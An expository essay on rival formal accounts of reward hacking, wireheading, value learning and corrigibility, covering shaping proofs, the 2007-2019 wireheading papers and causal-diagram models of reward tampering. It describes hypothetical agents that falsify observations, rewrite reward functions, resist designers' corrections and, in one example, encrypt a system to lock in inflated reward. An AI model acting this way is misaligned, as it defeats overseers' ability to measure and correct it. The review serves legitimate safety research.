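# How Rival Formal Frameworks for the Same AI Safety Problem Are Reconciled or Stay Apart

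## What it means for two formal frameworks to describe the same problem

AI safety researchers study how to make AI systems do what people intend, and how to keep those systems open to correction when they don't. Some of this work is mathematical. For example, a researcher who suspects that a machine will cheat at its task writes down a model of the machine, its surroundings and its task, then proves when cheating is to the machine's advantage. Different groups have often modeled the same problem without building on each other's work, so the field now has rival formal accounts of cheating, of learning what people want, and of accepting shutdown. An engineer who wants to rely on a safety guarantee needs to know whether a theorem from one account holds in another, but this is often unclear.

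A formal framework is a set of mathematical objects and assumptions in which researchers state a problem and prove results about it. A translation is a rule that turns statements in one framework into statements in another, with an account of what it keeps and loses. In physics, for example, Newton's mechanics starts from forces, while the version Lagrange published in 1788 starts from a quantity related to energy, and in standard cases the two yield the same motions. Weatherall (2018), in *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics*, asks whether Lagrange had a new theory or a new way of writing Newton's, and answers that it depends on what one takes the content of a theory to be.

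### The Markov decision process

Many frameworks in AI safety build on the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that makes one decision after another. For example, a robot might carry a parcel along a row of three places, which are the *states*: a depot (1), a corridor (2) and a hospital ward (3). The robot has two *actions*, go and wait. A *transition rule* gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. In this example, "go" always moves the robot one place on and "wait" always leaves it where it is. The ward is a *terminal state*, meaning that the process ends there. A *reward function* assigns a number to every step. Here the step from corridor to ward earns 10 and every other step earns 0.

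A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.5, a robot that goes straight to the ward collects 0 and then 10, for a return of 0.5 × 10 = 5. A policy's *expected return* is its average return over the runs that chance could produce. An *optimal policy* has the highest expected return available. This robot's optimal policy is to go at every opportunity. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that train an agent to find such policies.

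The model rests on the assumption that designers can choose rewards so that earning the most reward amounts to doing the task. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) question that assumption in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish the intended reward, which the designers want the agent to earn, from the observed reward, which the agent receives.

### Five recurring problems

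Reward hacking means gaining observed reward in a way the designers did not intend. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a simulated cleaning robot that learned to hide dirt under rugs. The robot ended with a sensor score of 23 out of 24 without taking any dirt to the bin.

Reward tampering is reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the process that produces its reward, for instance by rewriting the program that computes it. Everitt and colleagues distinguish this from gaming a badly chosen reward function, which leaves that process intact.

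Wireheading is an older, looser name for an agent stimulating its own reward signal, and researchers have used it in several senses. They usually compare it to a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure center of their own brains, and forgot to eat and sleep.

Value learning means inferring what people want from what they do or say, so that an agent can pursue it. Its basic obstacle is that many wants can explain the same behavior.

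A corrigible agent does not resist when people try to correct it or shut it down. Failures of corrigibility overlap with reward tampering, because an agent that blocks an update to its reward function both resists correction and interferes with its reward process.

### Two reward functions for one robot

Now suppose that a second designer alters the robot's reward function by adding to each step from a state s to a state s' the term

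F = γφ(s') − φ(s).

Here φ, the *potential*, assigns a number to each state, with 0 for terminal states. Practitioners call this potential-based shaping and use it to give a learning agent hints along the way. For example, Osei's cleaning robot had a potential based on its distance from the nearest dirt or the bin. For the delivery robot, let φ(1) = 2, φ(2) = 12 and φ(3) = 0.

| Step | First reward | F | Second reward |
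|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to corridor | 0 | 0.5 × 12 − 2 = 4 | 4 |
| Corridor to ward | 10 | 0.5 × 0 − 12 = −12 | −2 |
| Wait in depot | 0 | 0.5 × 2 − 2 = −1 | −1 |
| Wait in corridor | 0 | 0.5 × 12 − 12 = −6 | −6 |

The two reward functions disagree about every step. Over whole runs from the depot they agree closely.

| Behavior | First return | Second return |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the ward | 5 | 3 |
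| Wait once, then go | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to the corridor and wait forever | 0 | −2 |
| Wait in the depot forever | 0 | −2 |

Every return drops by 2, which is φ(1). Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) explain why in *Calculus on MDPs*. When the discounted shaping terms are summed over a run of T steps, the potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, leaving only γᵀφ(s_T) − φ(s₀). The first term approaches zero as the run continues, or is zero at a terminal state. The second depends only on where the robot started, which no policy can change. All policies therefore keep their ranking. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved the general result in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

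Without the condition on terminal states, the optimal policy can change. If φ(3) were −40 and the process still ended at the ward, the step into the ward would earn −22, and going straight there would return 4 + 0.5 × (−22) = −7. Waiting forever would still return −2, so the optimal policy would be never to deliver the parcel.

With the condition in place, the two reward functions are equivalent for choosing a policy, but they suggest different things about what the designer values. Under the first, the designer appears to care only about delivery. Under the second, the robot earns 4 for entering the corridor and loses 2 for making the delivery, which it does only because waiting would lose it more. A reader who took those numbers at face value would conclude that the designer disliked deliveries.

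### Equivalence for a stated purpose

Two frameworks are equivalent for a stated purpose when each translates into the other without losing what matters for that purpose. The robot example shows why the definition has to include the purpose. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise for reward functions. Let f be anything one can compute from a reward function, such as an optimal policy or a ranking of runs. Two reward functions are equivalent with respect to f when f gives the same output for both. Data about what humans want is then good enough for computing f if f gives the same output for any two reward functions that the data cannot distinguish.

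An observer who only watches the robot cannot tell its two reward functions apart, even with more or better data of the same kind. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that expert behavior determines a reward only up to a potential. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that, under a standard model of a slightly random decision-maker, the logarithm of each action's probability is itself a reward function that fits the behavior perfectly, even though it restates what the person did without explaining why.

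Asking people to compare short pieces of behavior does distinguish the two reward functions. A person who holds the first prefers the step into the ward (10) to the step into the corridor (0), while a person who holds the second prefers the corridor (4) to the ward (−2). Skalse and colleagues proved that such comparisons determine the reward of every possible step, given unlimited data and a particular model of human error. But if people compare only whole runs from the depot, the shift of 2 applies to both runs, so their answers can't distinguish the two functions.

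Whether two reward functions are equivalent for choosing a policy also depends on where the policy will run. Suppose an action can lead by chance to either of two places. Moving reward from one outcome to the other while keeping the average fixed does not change the best policy. If the odds are different, however, the same move can change the average, and with it the best policy. Skalse and colleagues showed that a reward function learned under one set of odds may be almost arbitrary wherever the odds differ. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy whatever the odds. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) uses this property to search among the shaped versions of a reward function, all equivalent for the agent, for one that people can read more easily.

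Philosophers of science have looked for a purely formal test of equivalence, with mixed results. Under one candidate, definitional equivalence, two theories are equivalent if the terms of each can be defined in the vocabulary of the other so that both then prove the same sentences. Weatherall repeats the well-known objection that the mathematics of a pollen grain jostling in water also describes stock prices. Replacing "position" with "price" translates one theory into the other, yet nobody thinks they are about the same thing. Barrett and Halvorson (2015), in *Morita Equivalence*, compare definitional equivalence with a rival test and find the first too strict and the second too liberal. The pollen example matters for AI safety because a translation between two accounts of shutdown has to match what the symbols stand for as well as the equations.

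### Four relations between frameworks

The broadest comparison of this kind in reinforcement learning is *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023), which covers 17 ways of stating an objective. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, it determines whether one formalism can produce every ranking of policies that the other can, in every environment. The paper compares rankings rather than optimal policies because training often fails to reach the optimum, and a correct ranking still gives a useful signal during training.

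Some pairs of formalisms are *equivalent*. One formalism scores a policy by how often it is expected to make each possible transition, with later transitions discounted. Another gives the agent several reward functions and combines their expected returns using any formula the designer chooses. Both can express exactly the same rankings of policies, but that doesn't guarantee that an agent can be trained with either. The second may need a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state. The delivery robot would need 3 × 2 × 3 = 18, and the number could be unworkable in a realistic environment.

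In other pairs, one formalism contains the other. A reward machine is a reward function with a small memory of what has happened so far. An ordinary reward function is a reward machine whose memory has only one setting, so reward machines can express every ordinary reward function as well as rewards that depend on earlier events.

A *one-way theorem* links two frameworks when a result in the first implies a result in the second, but the converse requires a further condition. Jenner and colleagues restate shaping in a version of calculus, where a shaping term corresponds to a gradient. Adding the gradient of any bounded potential leaves optimal policies unchanged. The converse is that any added reward that always leaves optimal policies unchanged is such a gradient. This requires that wherever two different next states are possible, the agent has different actions that can lead to them. The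 delivery robot meets this condition. An agent with a single action whose outcome is random does not, and its only policy stays optimal under any added reward.

Two frameworks are *incompatible* when neither can express the other without losing something the purpose requires, or when their assumptions contradict each other. Linear temporal logic states objectives as formulas that are true or false of a run, such as "the parcel eventually arrives". Because a formula has only two possible values, it cannot strictly rank three guaranteed outcomes: delivered, stuck in the corridor, and stuck in the depot. Limit average reward, which scores the average reward per step over an endless run, can rank all three. But it ignores anything that happens only early on, so it cannot favor a robot that delivers promptly over one that delivers late, whereas temporal logic can. Subramani and colleagues found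 such mutual limits among several formalisms in practical use.

### Agreement in the mathematics and agreement among researchers

Two research communities can have the same theorem and barely be aware that they share it. Economists have long studied dynamic discrete choice, the problem of recovering people's preferences from a series of decisions, which is close to value learning from demonstrations. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* credits its theorem on potentials both to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), who worked on discrete choice, and to Cao and colleagues (2021), who worked on reinforcement learning.

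Conversely, a formal test can count two frameworks as inequivalent even though the people who use them treat them as the same. Physicists write electromagnetism with either fields or potentials and switch freely between the two. Many different potentials correspond to one field, so the two formulations fail a test that requires a unique translation in both directions. Weatherall resolves this by following what physicists already do and treating potentials that yield the same field as the same, so that the formulations pass. A similar but more troublesome case occurs in AI safety, where people share a word such as "wireheading" but define it differently.

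### The available evidence

Two frameworks can be mathematically equivalent even when separate research communities use them, so no single kind of evidence covers both the mathematics and the communities. The published record can show when each framework appeared and whether its authors knew of the others. Translating two frameworks into a common language, such as causal influence diagrams (graphs of what causes what, with marked nodes for an agent's decisions and goals), can show which assumptions they share and which details are lost. Proofs can establish whether two methods are the same under stated conditions. One such proof connects reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on a reward learned from people's judgments, with training directly on their preferences.

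Experiments show whether definitions that differ on paper pick out different behavior in trained systems, a question that proofs leave open. Cryptography, causal inference, privacy and fairness have long enough histories to show what researchers did after someone proved a connection between frameworks. Citation and co-authorship data can show on a larger scale whether people began to read and work with each other, but rarely why.

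## The published record: how several accounts of wireheading arose, 2007 to 2019

Between 2007 and 2019, at least fifteen researchers published accounts of why an AI agent might tamper with its own goals, senses or rewards. Reference lists and acknowledgements show that most of these accounts were not independent of one another, even though they use different mathematical objects and sometimes reach opposite conclusions about similar agents.

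Many of them also start from the same idealized agent, AIXI, defined by Hutter (2005). AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but researchers can prove things about it. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. The full list of these exchanges is its *history*. Unlike in a Markov decision process, what happens next may depend on the whole history.

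### Agents that can rewrite themselves

Schmidhuber (2007) treated self-modification as a way to build better agents. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes his "Gödel machine" as an agent that may rewrite any part of its source code once it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility. A *utility function* scores what happens, much as a reward function does, but the agent computes the score itself instead of receiving it from outside. The machine judges each rewrite by its current utility function. Schmidhuber concluded in 2009 that it would change that function only if the change was useful by the function's current standard.

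Omohundro (2008) reached a similar conclusion without mathematics. An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self still has that goal, so a sufficiently intelligent agent has reason to protect its goals from change. A chess agent that wants to win would not swap that goal for one that every outcome satisfies. But an agent that preserves its goal may still falsify its observations. If the goal is to maximize a number that depends only on what the agent observes, false observations can achieve it perfectly.

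### The delusion box and two alternatives to reward

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) let an agent modeled on AIXI alter its own inputs through a *delusion box* placed between the environment and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a function d. When the environment sends the observation o, the agent receives d(o), so it can give itself any observation.

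*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) restates Ring and Orseau's argument for a reinforcement learning agent. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that the agent believes with probability p that a delusion box exists. A plan to use the box is worth at least p per step, because a real box always delivers reward 1. A plan to do without it is worth at most rp + (1 − p), where r is the average honest reward if the box exists, and the term 1 − p allows for perfect rewards if it doesn't. With r = 0.8, using the box is the better plan once p exceeds 5/6, and exploration can bring p as close to 1 as the agent needs. Hibbard pointed out that this is not quite a complete proof, although Ring and Orseau wrote it formally.

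Ring and Orseau considered three other agents. One seeks a goal defined by its observations, and another tries to predict its next observation. Both also choose the box, since it can make the goal appear reached or the next observation easy to guess. Ring and Orseau found that only the third, which seeks knowledge, behaved completely as expected, because observations it made up itself would teach it nothing. They also considered environments that can read and overwrite the agent's code, and concluded that a reinforcement learning agent would then, under reasonable circumstances, behave exactly like one whose only task is to survive.

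In a related paper in the same conference volume, Dewey (2011) argued that reinforcement learning agents would rearrange their surroundings to obtain reward, whether or not this achieved what their designers wanted. He defined an *observation-utility maximizer*, which has no reward signal and applies its own utility function to its history. Designers can seldom write down a suitable function, so Dewey also defined an agent that learns one. It assigns each candidate function U a probability that depends on the evidence, and values a history h at Σ P(U | h) U(h). The design works only if the designers correctly specify what counts as evidence for each candidate.

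Hibbard responded to both papers in a 2012 journal article, which bases utility on the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. The agent first finds the program that best explains its history, then scores that program's hidden states, weighting each by its probability. Hibbard took the idea from his own experience. His dogs were out of sight as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and this belief influenced his motives.

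One of his two examples has a bit that the agent can observe directly. The bit keeps its value for four steps, then takes a new value at random. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the bit. If it leaves its observations unaltered, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it writes its own observations, it loses track of the bit and averages 0.5, so it does not use the delusion box.

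Hibbard's result does not contradict Ring and Orseau's, which covers utility functions that depend only on observations. Hibbard's agent also builds its model from its actions, so it can predict that some actions will blind it. Hibbard acknowledged that he had shown this only by example. In a fully predictable world, an agent with a correct model would gain nothing by continuing to observe. The designers must also describe what they care about in terms that match something in the learned model. On a web page titled *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard argued that an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

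Hibbard also proved that an agent offered the chance to change its utility function will decline. The proof assumes that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement and that the environment cannot read or write its program. Ring and Orseau had deliberately let the environment do both.

### Self-modification and false evidence, 2016

Everitt, Hutter and their co-authors divided the problem between two companion papers. One, by Everitt, Filan and colleagues, covers agents that change themselves. Every action in their model combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. The outcome depends on how the agent evaluates the future.

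| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Its current policy, in the basic version | Makes every outcome count as perfect |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | Its current policy | Indifferent to changing itself, so may do so by accident |
| Realistic | The one it has now | The policy it will have then | Makes only harmless changes |

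Their example is a chess agent that finds a bug in its text interface. By submitting a command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent makes the change because the new function guarantees maximum utility at every future step. A realistic agent predicts that it would play badly afterwards, and it declines because it evaluates that outcome with its current utility function, which values winning.

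This result makes Omohundro's argument more exact by showing that goal preservation requires an agent that foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its current goals. It also strengthens Hibbard's theorem, which established only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unchanged. Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved that every optimal policy of a realistic agent makes essentially harmless changes. The same property makes corrigibility harder to achieve, because a realistic agent will resist designers who want to correct a mistaken utility function.

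The theorem does not prevent the chess agent from hacking the chessboard program so that it reports a win. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, address that possibility. In their model, a person looks at the state s of the world and gives an honest reward. A distortion, which the agent may have introduced, then turns it into the reward r that the agent observes. The agent treats r as evidence about the person's unknown utility function u. It has one set of beliefs, B, about what it will observe, and another, C, about u. The value of an action a is

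V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) C(u | s, r) u(s),

where the sum runs over all states, rewards and utility functions.

The paper proved that an agent that learns its goal in this way is equivalent to one that pursues reward, and so is no safer. After observing r in state s, the agent keeps only those utility functions that assign r to s. The average of u(s) over these is r, so the formula reduces to expected observed reward.

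The proposed remedy is to let the agent take an action only if, in every state that could follow, its prediction of the observed reward agrees with what its beliefs about the person's utility function u imply. For example, suppose a chess agent is two-thirds sure that the person dislikes its losing (utility −1) and one-third sure that the person likes it (utility +1). A neutral outcome is worth 0 either way. Without the constraint, the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to always report 1. That report is consistent only with a person who likes losing, so the agent values the plan at 1. The constraint forbids the plan, because the agent is certain to observe 1 while its beliefs about u give that reward a probability of only 1/3. Losing without tampering with the sensor is worth (1/3) − (2/3) = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral outcome.

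The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward, and it requires B and C to agree wherever there is no distortion. How to guarantee that agreement remained an open question. In a toy model with 20 states, the ordinary reinforcement learning agent always chose a state with a falsified maximum reward, while under most settings the constrained agent could choose only undistorted states.

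An appendix restates Hibbard's idea as a utility function that ignores the state of the agent's sensors. Hibbard objected privately that his model-based functions were different in spirit. A footnote records his objection and the reply that a similar argument seemed to apply to both. This is an early case of a researcher disputing whether others had restated his framework faithfully.

### Corrupt rewards, 2017

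In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues returned to Markov decision processes and added one object, a *corruption function* that maps the intended reward in each state to the observed reward. This corrupt-reward decision process covers four kinds of error. In the first, a boat-racing agent circles a lagoon hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. In the second, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. In the third, which the paper calls wireheading, an agent hijacks its reward channel. In the fourth, a robot that learns by watching a person misreads what the person does.

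The paper measures failure by *regret*, the shortfall in intended reward compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. If any corruption is possible, no agent can guarantee less than half the greatest regret any agent could suffer. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. Suppose the house robot observes reward 1 in the shower and 0 when it bakes cakes. Both readings are correct in one world and wrong in its mirror image, where showering is worth 0 and baking is worth 1. The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both. If it always showers, it earns no intended reward in the mirror world, and if it splits its time equally, it loses half the available reward in each.

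Limiting the corruption doesn't necessarily help. In some cases with at most two corrupt states, where the agent can reach any state and stay there, an agent that uses observed reward only as evidence of intended reward can still do almost as badly as possible. With 100 states that might be corrupt, its average regret per step can approach 0.99 out of 1.

The agent in the 2016 proposal also treats reward as evidence, but this result may not apply to it because the two papers make different assumptions. Everitt and Hutter assumed that rewards are accurate unless the agent deliberately falsifies them, so removing the incentive to falsify them was enough. In the 2017 model, the reward in the shower is corrupt whatever the robot wants. The 2017 paper also assumes that corruption is a fixed property of each state, and leaves agents that build delusion boxes around themselves to future work.

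Their main remedy is *decoupled feedback*, which lets an agent in one state learn about the reward of another. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the intended reward of any state on which it gets reports from either a state known to be safe or more than 2q different states. With more than 2q reports (at least three when q = 1), the majority must be correct. An agent that aims at intended reward then has zero average regret in the long run.

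Ordinary reinforcement learning fails this condition if there is any corruption, because the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. Learning by watching a person act is a borderline case, since each action reveals something only about states within reach. Stories can describe almost any state from almost anywhere, and a supervisor can evaluate any situation from the safety of the lab, so both can meet the condition.

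When decoupled feedback is unavailable, the paper suggests having the agent choose at random among all states with a high observed reward. In a small simulated grid with four good tiles and one corrupt tile, a standard learning agent averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but an intended reward of only 0.009. Choosing at random among high-reward tiles raised the intended reward to as much as 0.77, although results varied widely between runs.

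### Partially embedded agents, 2019

That simulation ran on a platform described in *AIXIjs* (2017), which has its own wireheading demonstration. In that demonstration, one tile of a grid lets the agent alter its sensors so that every reward reads as about 10¹⁶, roughly the largest whole number that the programming language handles safely.

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) used the same platform in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*. An *embedded* agent is part of its environment, with no clear boundary through which inputs and outputs pass, so it may be able to modify its own internals. Majha and colleagues started from AIXI, which stands wholly outside its environment, and embedded it piece by piece to see what opportunities for wireheading appeared. They called an embedded agent wirehead-vulnerable if it chooses to behave differently from an agent without access to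 its own internals. They also conjectured that the only other way for an agent's goals to conflict with its designers' is specification gaming, in which the agent exploits a badly stated objective.

### Who cited whom

Before 2016 the authors of these accounts were mostly different people, but they read one another, and Orseau connects most of the later papers.

| Paper | Earlier accounts cited | Personal links |
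|---|---|---|
| Ring and Orseau (2011) | Schmidhuber | Schmidhuber co-edited the volume |
| Hibbard (2011) | Schmidhuber, Omohundro, Ring and Orseau, Dewey | Thanks Orseau |
| Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) | All of the above | Thanks Orseau |
| Everitt and Hutter (2016) | Omohundro, Ring and Orseau, Dewey, Hibbard | Corresponded with Hibbard |
| Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) | Ring and Orseau | Orseau is a co-author |

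Dewey's paper and that of Ring and Orseau come closest to being simultaneous, since they appeared together, but according to a forum wiki entry edited by Dixon-Luinenburg (2020), Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. The accounts after 2011 are better read as revisions of shared work than as separate discoveries. When two of them agree that an agent will protect its utility function, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had been developed independently.

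### One word, several meanings

The meaning of "wireheading" varied between authors. Hibbard called the delusion box "in a sense" a formalization of it, and later, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), described the same problem as corruption of the utility function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues reserved the word for agents that subvert evidence or reward from the environment, and explicitly excluded self-modification. Majha and colleagues treated modification of the agent's internal parts as central to wireheading.

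In *Defining AI wireheading*, a forum post from no later than November 2019, Armstrong tried to find what the usual examples have in common. He imagined an AI that controls the weather and earns reward for raising air pressure, then asked which of its possible tricks were wireheading. He answered that an agent wireheads if it manipulates a narrow measurement channel instead of pursuing the goal that the channel should measure. A channel is narrow if it is much smaller than the thing it measures, as a barometer is much smaller than the atmosphere.

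The table compares his definition, "narrow channel", with three others. "False evidence" is the 2016 definition by Everitt, Filan and colleagues. "Diverging utility", from a post that Armstrong criticized, counts any gap between the true utility and a substitute as wireheading. "Direct signal" comes from *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, which separates four things people have called wireheading and keeps the word for direct tampering with the reward signal that enters the learning algorithm. The last column uses the terms that Everitt later adopted.

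| Trick | Narrow channel | False evidence | Diverging utility | Direct signal | Everitt's later terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite its internal reward counter | Yes | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Reward tampering |
| Alter the wire into the counter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reward tampering |
| Threaten the people who set the reward | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Reward tampering |
| Make all barometers report high pressure | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Reward tampering |
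| Pump air into small domes around the barometers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Reward tampering, arguably |
| Fill the atmosphere with carbon dioxide | No | No | Yes | No | Reward gaming |

Armstrong supplied the verdicts for his own definition and noted that the carbon dioxide trick could fit the "diverging utility" definition. The other entries apply each definition's wording to his examples. The wire is the only example on which all four definitions clearly agree. The reward counter is debatable under "false evidence" because it might hold incoming reward or be part of the agent's own goal system, and changing the goal system would be self-modification instead. The domes are hard to classify in Everitt's terms because the barometers still correctly measure the air around them.

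Armstrong accepted that his definition has no sharp boundary. If the domes grew and merged until they enclosed the planet, wireheading would gradually become actually raising the air pressure. One reader objected that no reasonably simple utility function would lead an agent to build medium-sized domes. Armstrong also thought the boat-racing agent was probably not wireheading, because its small world contains little besides targets to hit. The same behavior in a rich city-building game might count as wireheading.

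Everitt replied under the post that he had recently moved away from the word "wireheading". His broadest category was now reward hacking, or reward corruption, which he divided into reward tampering and "reward gaming", his name for exploiting a flawed reward process without changing it. Tampering can target the reward function, the observations, or the preferences of a person giving feedback. He chose these terms because readers can tell what "reward function tampering" means, and how it differs from observation tampering, without looking up a definition. He agreed that Armstrong had captured what people usually mean by wireheading, and translated that meaning as "tampering with goal measurement".

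Another reader doubted that the distinction was useful, arguing that every kind of reward hacking has the same solution, a reward function that matches the real goal. The reply was that different failures might need different solutions. The formal results support this. A realistic agent has no reason to rewrite its utility function but may still falsify its observations, and decoupled feedback corrects bad readings without making an agent corrigible.

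The word "wireheading" is still in use, usually with an explanation. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* notes that the behavior in its title is "sometimes called wireheading". *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines wireheading as reward hacking that interferes with how rewards are computed or observed, which is close to Everitt's "reward tampering".

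### What the paper trail leaves out

Publications establish dates and often show borrowing and changes of wording, but a missing citation is poor evidence that authors did not know a work. The 2017 paper on corrupt rewards cites neither of the 2016 papers, although Everitt and Hutter worked on all three. Acknowledgements sometimes record influences that citations miss. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) credit Toby Ord with the initial idea of sorting types of wireheading.

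The published record rarely shows why researchers chose a framework. Everitt and Hutter used AIXI-style histories for self-modification in 2016 and a Markov decision process for corrupt rewards in 2017. The 2017 paper calls its model a natural extension of the standard one but does not compare it with the earlier models. Their 2018 report borrows from both traditions and adds causal graphs. A 2019 paper built on causal influence diagrams replaced that report. The change of framework may reflect new co-authors, a different audience or a better fit to the problem. In his forum reply, Everitt explains only his choice of words.

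## Translating reward tampering into causal diagrams

In 2019, Everitt and Hutter replaced their report with the first version of the paper that distinguishes intended from observed reward. Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna joined them for a 2021 revision. Most earlier papers had restated one or two predecessors at a time, but this one expressed a group of problems and proposed remedies in a single graphical language. Each kind of tampering corresponds to a path through a diagram, and each remedy corresponds to a change that removes the path.

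### Causal influence diagrams and the path rule

Decision analysts have used influence diagrams since the 1980s to represent a choice and what the chooser knows and wants. In a causal influence diagram, the arrows stand for cause and effect and never form a loop. Circles are chance events, squares are an agent's decisions, and diamonds are utility nodes, whose sum the agent tries to maximize. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

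*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The recommendation is the decision, and the person's fitness is the utility. Physical activity also affects fitness, but the program cannot observe it. The program receives only a fitness tracker's step count, which depends on activity. The diagram therefore has solid arrows from activity to fitness, from activity to step count and from recommendation to fitness, and a dotted arrow from step count to recommendation.

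An instrumental goal is something an agent has reason to bring about because it helps the agent obtain reward. A variable can be an instrumental goal only if the agent can affect it and it affects the agent's score. In the diagram, the variable must therefore lie on a directed path (a chain of arrows) from a decision to a utility node. Making people more active cannot be an instrumental goal for the calorie program, because no arrow leads from its recommendation to their activity. If eating more gave people the energy to exercise, an accurate diagram would have a path from the recommendation through later exercise to fitness, and exercise could then be an instrumental goal.

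Dotted arrows complicate the rule. When a variable affects the score only because the agent will see it and act on it, the agent has reason to make the variable more informative, but no reason to push it in a particular direction. The 2019 version of the reward tampering paper therefore did not count this as an incentive to tamper. Other dotted arrows make no difference. If the calorie program also sees an estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count, the estimate adds nothing to what the program knows, so a modeler can delete its arrow. Modelers can find such arrows from the graph alone, using a standard test called d-separation.

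The path rule can rule out an instrumental goal, but it cannot prove that an agent has one. If there is no path through a variable, no probabilities or rewards attached to the diagram could make that variable worth influencing. If there is a path, some probabilities and rewards would make it worth influencing, but the actual ones may not. For diagrams with a single decision, Everitt and colleagues proved that a graph is *compatible* with an incentive to change a variable exactly when a path leads from the variable to a utility node once the useless dotted arrows are removed.

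### Two ways to tamper

An ordinary Markov decision process has a fixed reward function, so nobody needs to draw it as something that can change. But a real reward function is a program on some computer, and a capable agent might alter it. Everitt and colleagues therefore give the reward function a node of its own at every step. Write A₁ for the agent's first action, S₂ for the next state of the world, Θ₂ for the reward function in force at that point and R₂ for the reward. The action can now affect the reward by two routes:

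- A₁ → S₂ → R₂, in which the agent changes the world
- A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, in which the agent changes how the world is scored.

The designers want the agent to use the first route. The second is *reward function tampering*. In one hypothetical example, a program managing a computer network detects that a number in memory matches its reward. It raises the number far beyond the normal range, then encrypts the system so nobody can lower the number.

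*Input tampering* falsifies the reward function's input without changing the function itself. The causal path runs from the action, through the process that turns the world's state into an observation, to the observation and then the reward. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving.

The 2019 version had a third category, in which the agent manipulates or blocks the human feedback that trains its reward function. The 2021 revision treats this as a form of reward function tampering. It also describes input tampering as a kind of gaming, because a false input exploits a reward function that cannot distinguish it from a true one. Everitt's 2019 forum reply had treated tampering and gaming as separate, so the terminology kept changing even with one set of diagrams.

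Input tampering is also harder to define than the path suggests. Taping a picture over a camera lens changes the relationship between the image and the features of the world that matter for the task, but it doesn't change how the camera works, since the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues count it as tampering when the agent moves that relationship outside its intended range. By this standard, putting small domes around Armstrong's barometers counts as tampering.

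### Rocks and diamonds

The paper's running example is a grid in which an agent pushes objects into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there and do not want rocks. Two of the tiles are switches that hold the weights of the reward function, and a weight flips between +1 and −1 when the agent stands on its tile. At each step the agent receives

observed reward = (diamond weight × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock weight × rocks in the goal area).

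The weights start at +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, as the designers intend. The 2021 version of this grid contains one diamond and two rocks, while an introductory version without switches has three rocks. The table gives the reward per step once the agent has finished moving objects, assuming the goal area has room for all three.

| Agent | Behavior | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
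| Standard | Flips the rock switch, then brings everything | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Plans around future changes to its reward function | Keeps off the switches and brings the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Ignores future changes, and its route misses the switches | Brings the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Ignores future changes, and its route crosses the rock switch | Flips the switch by accident, then brings everything | 3 | −1 |

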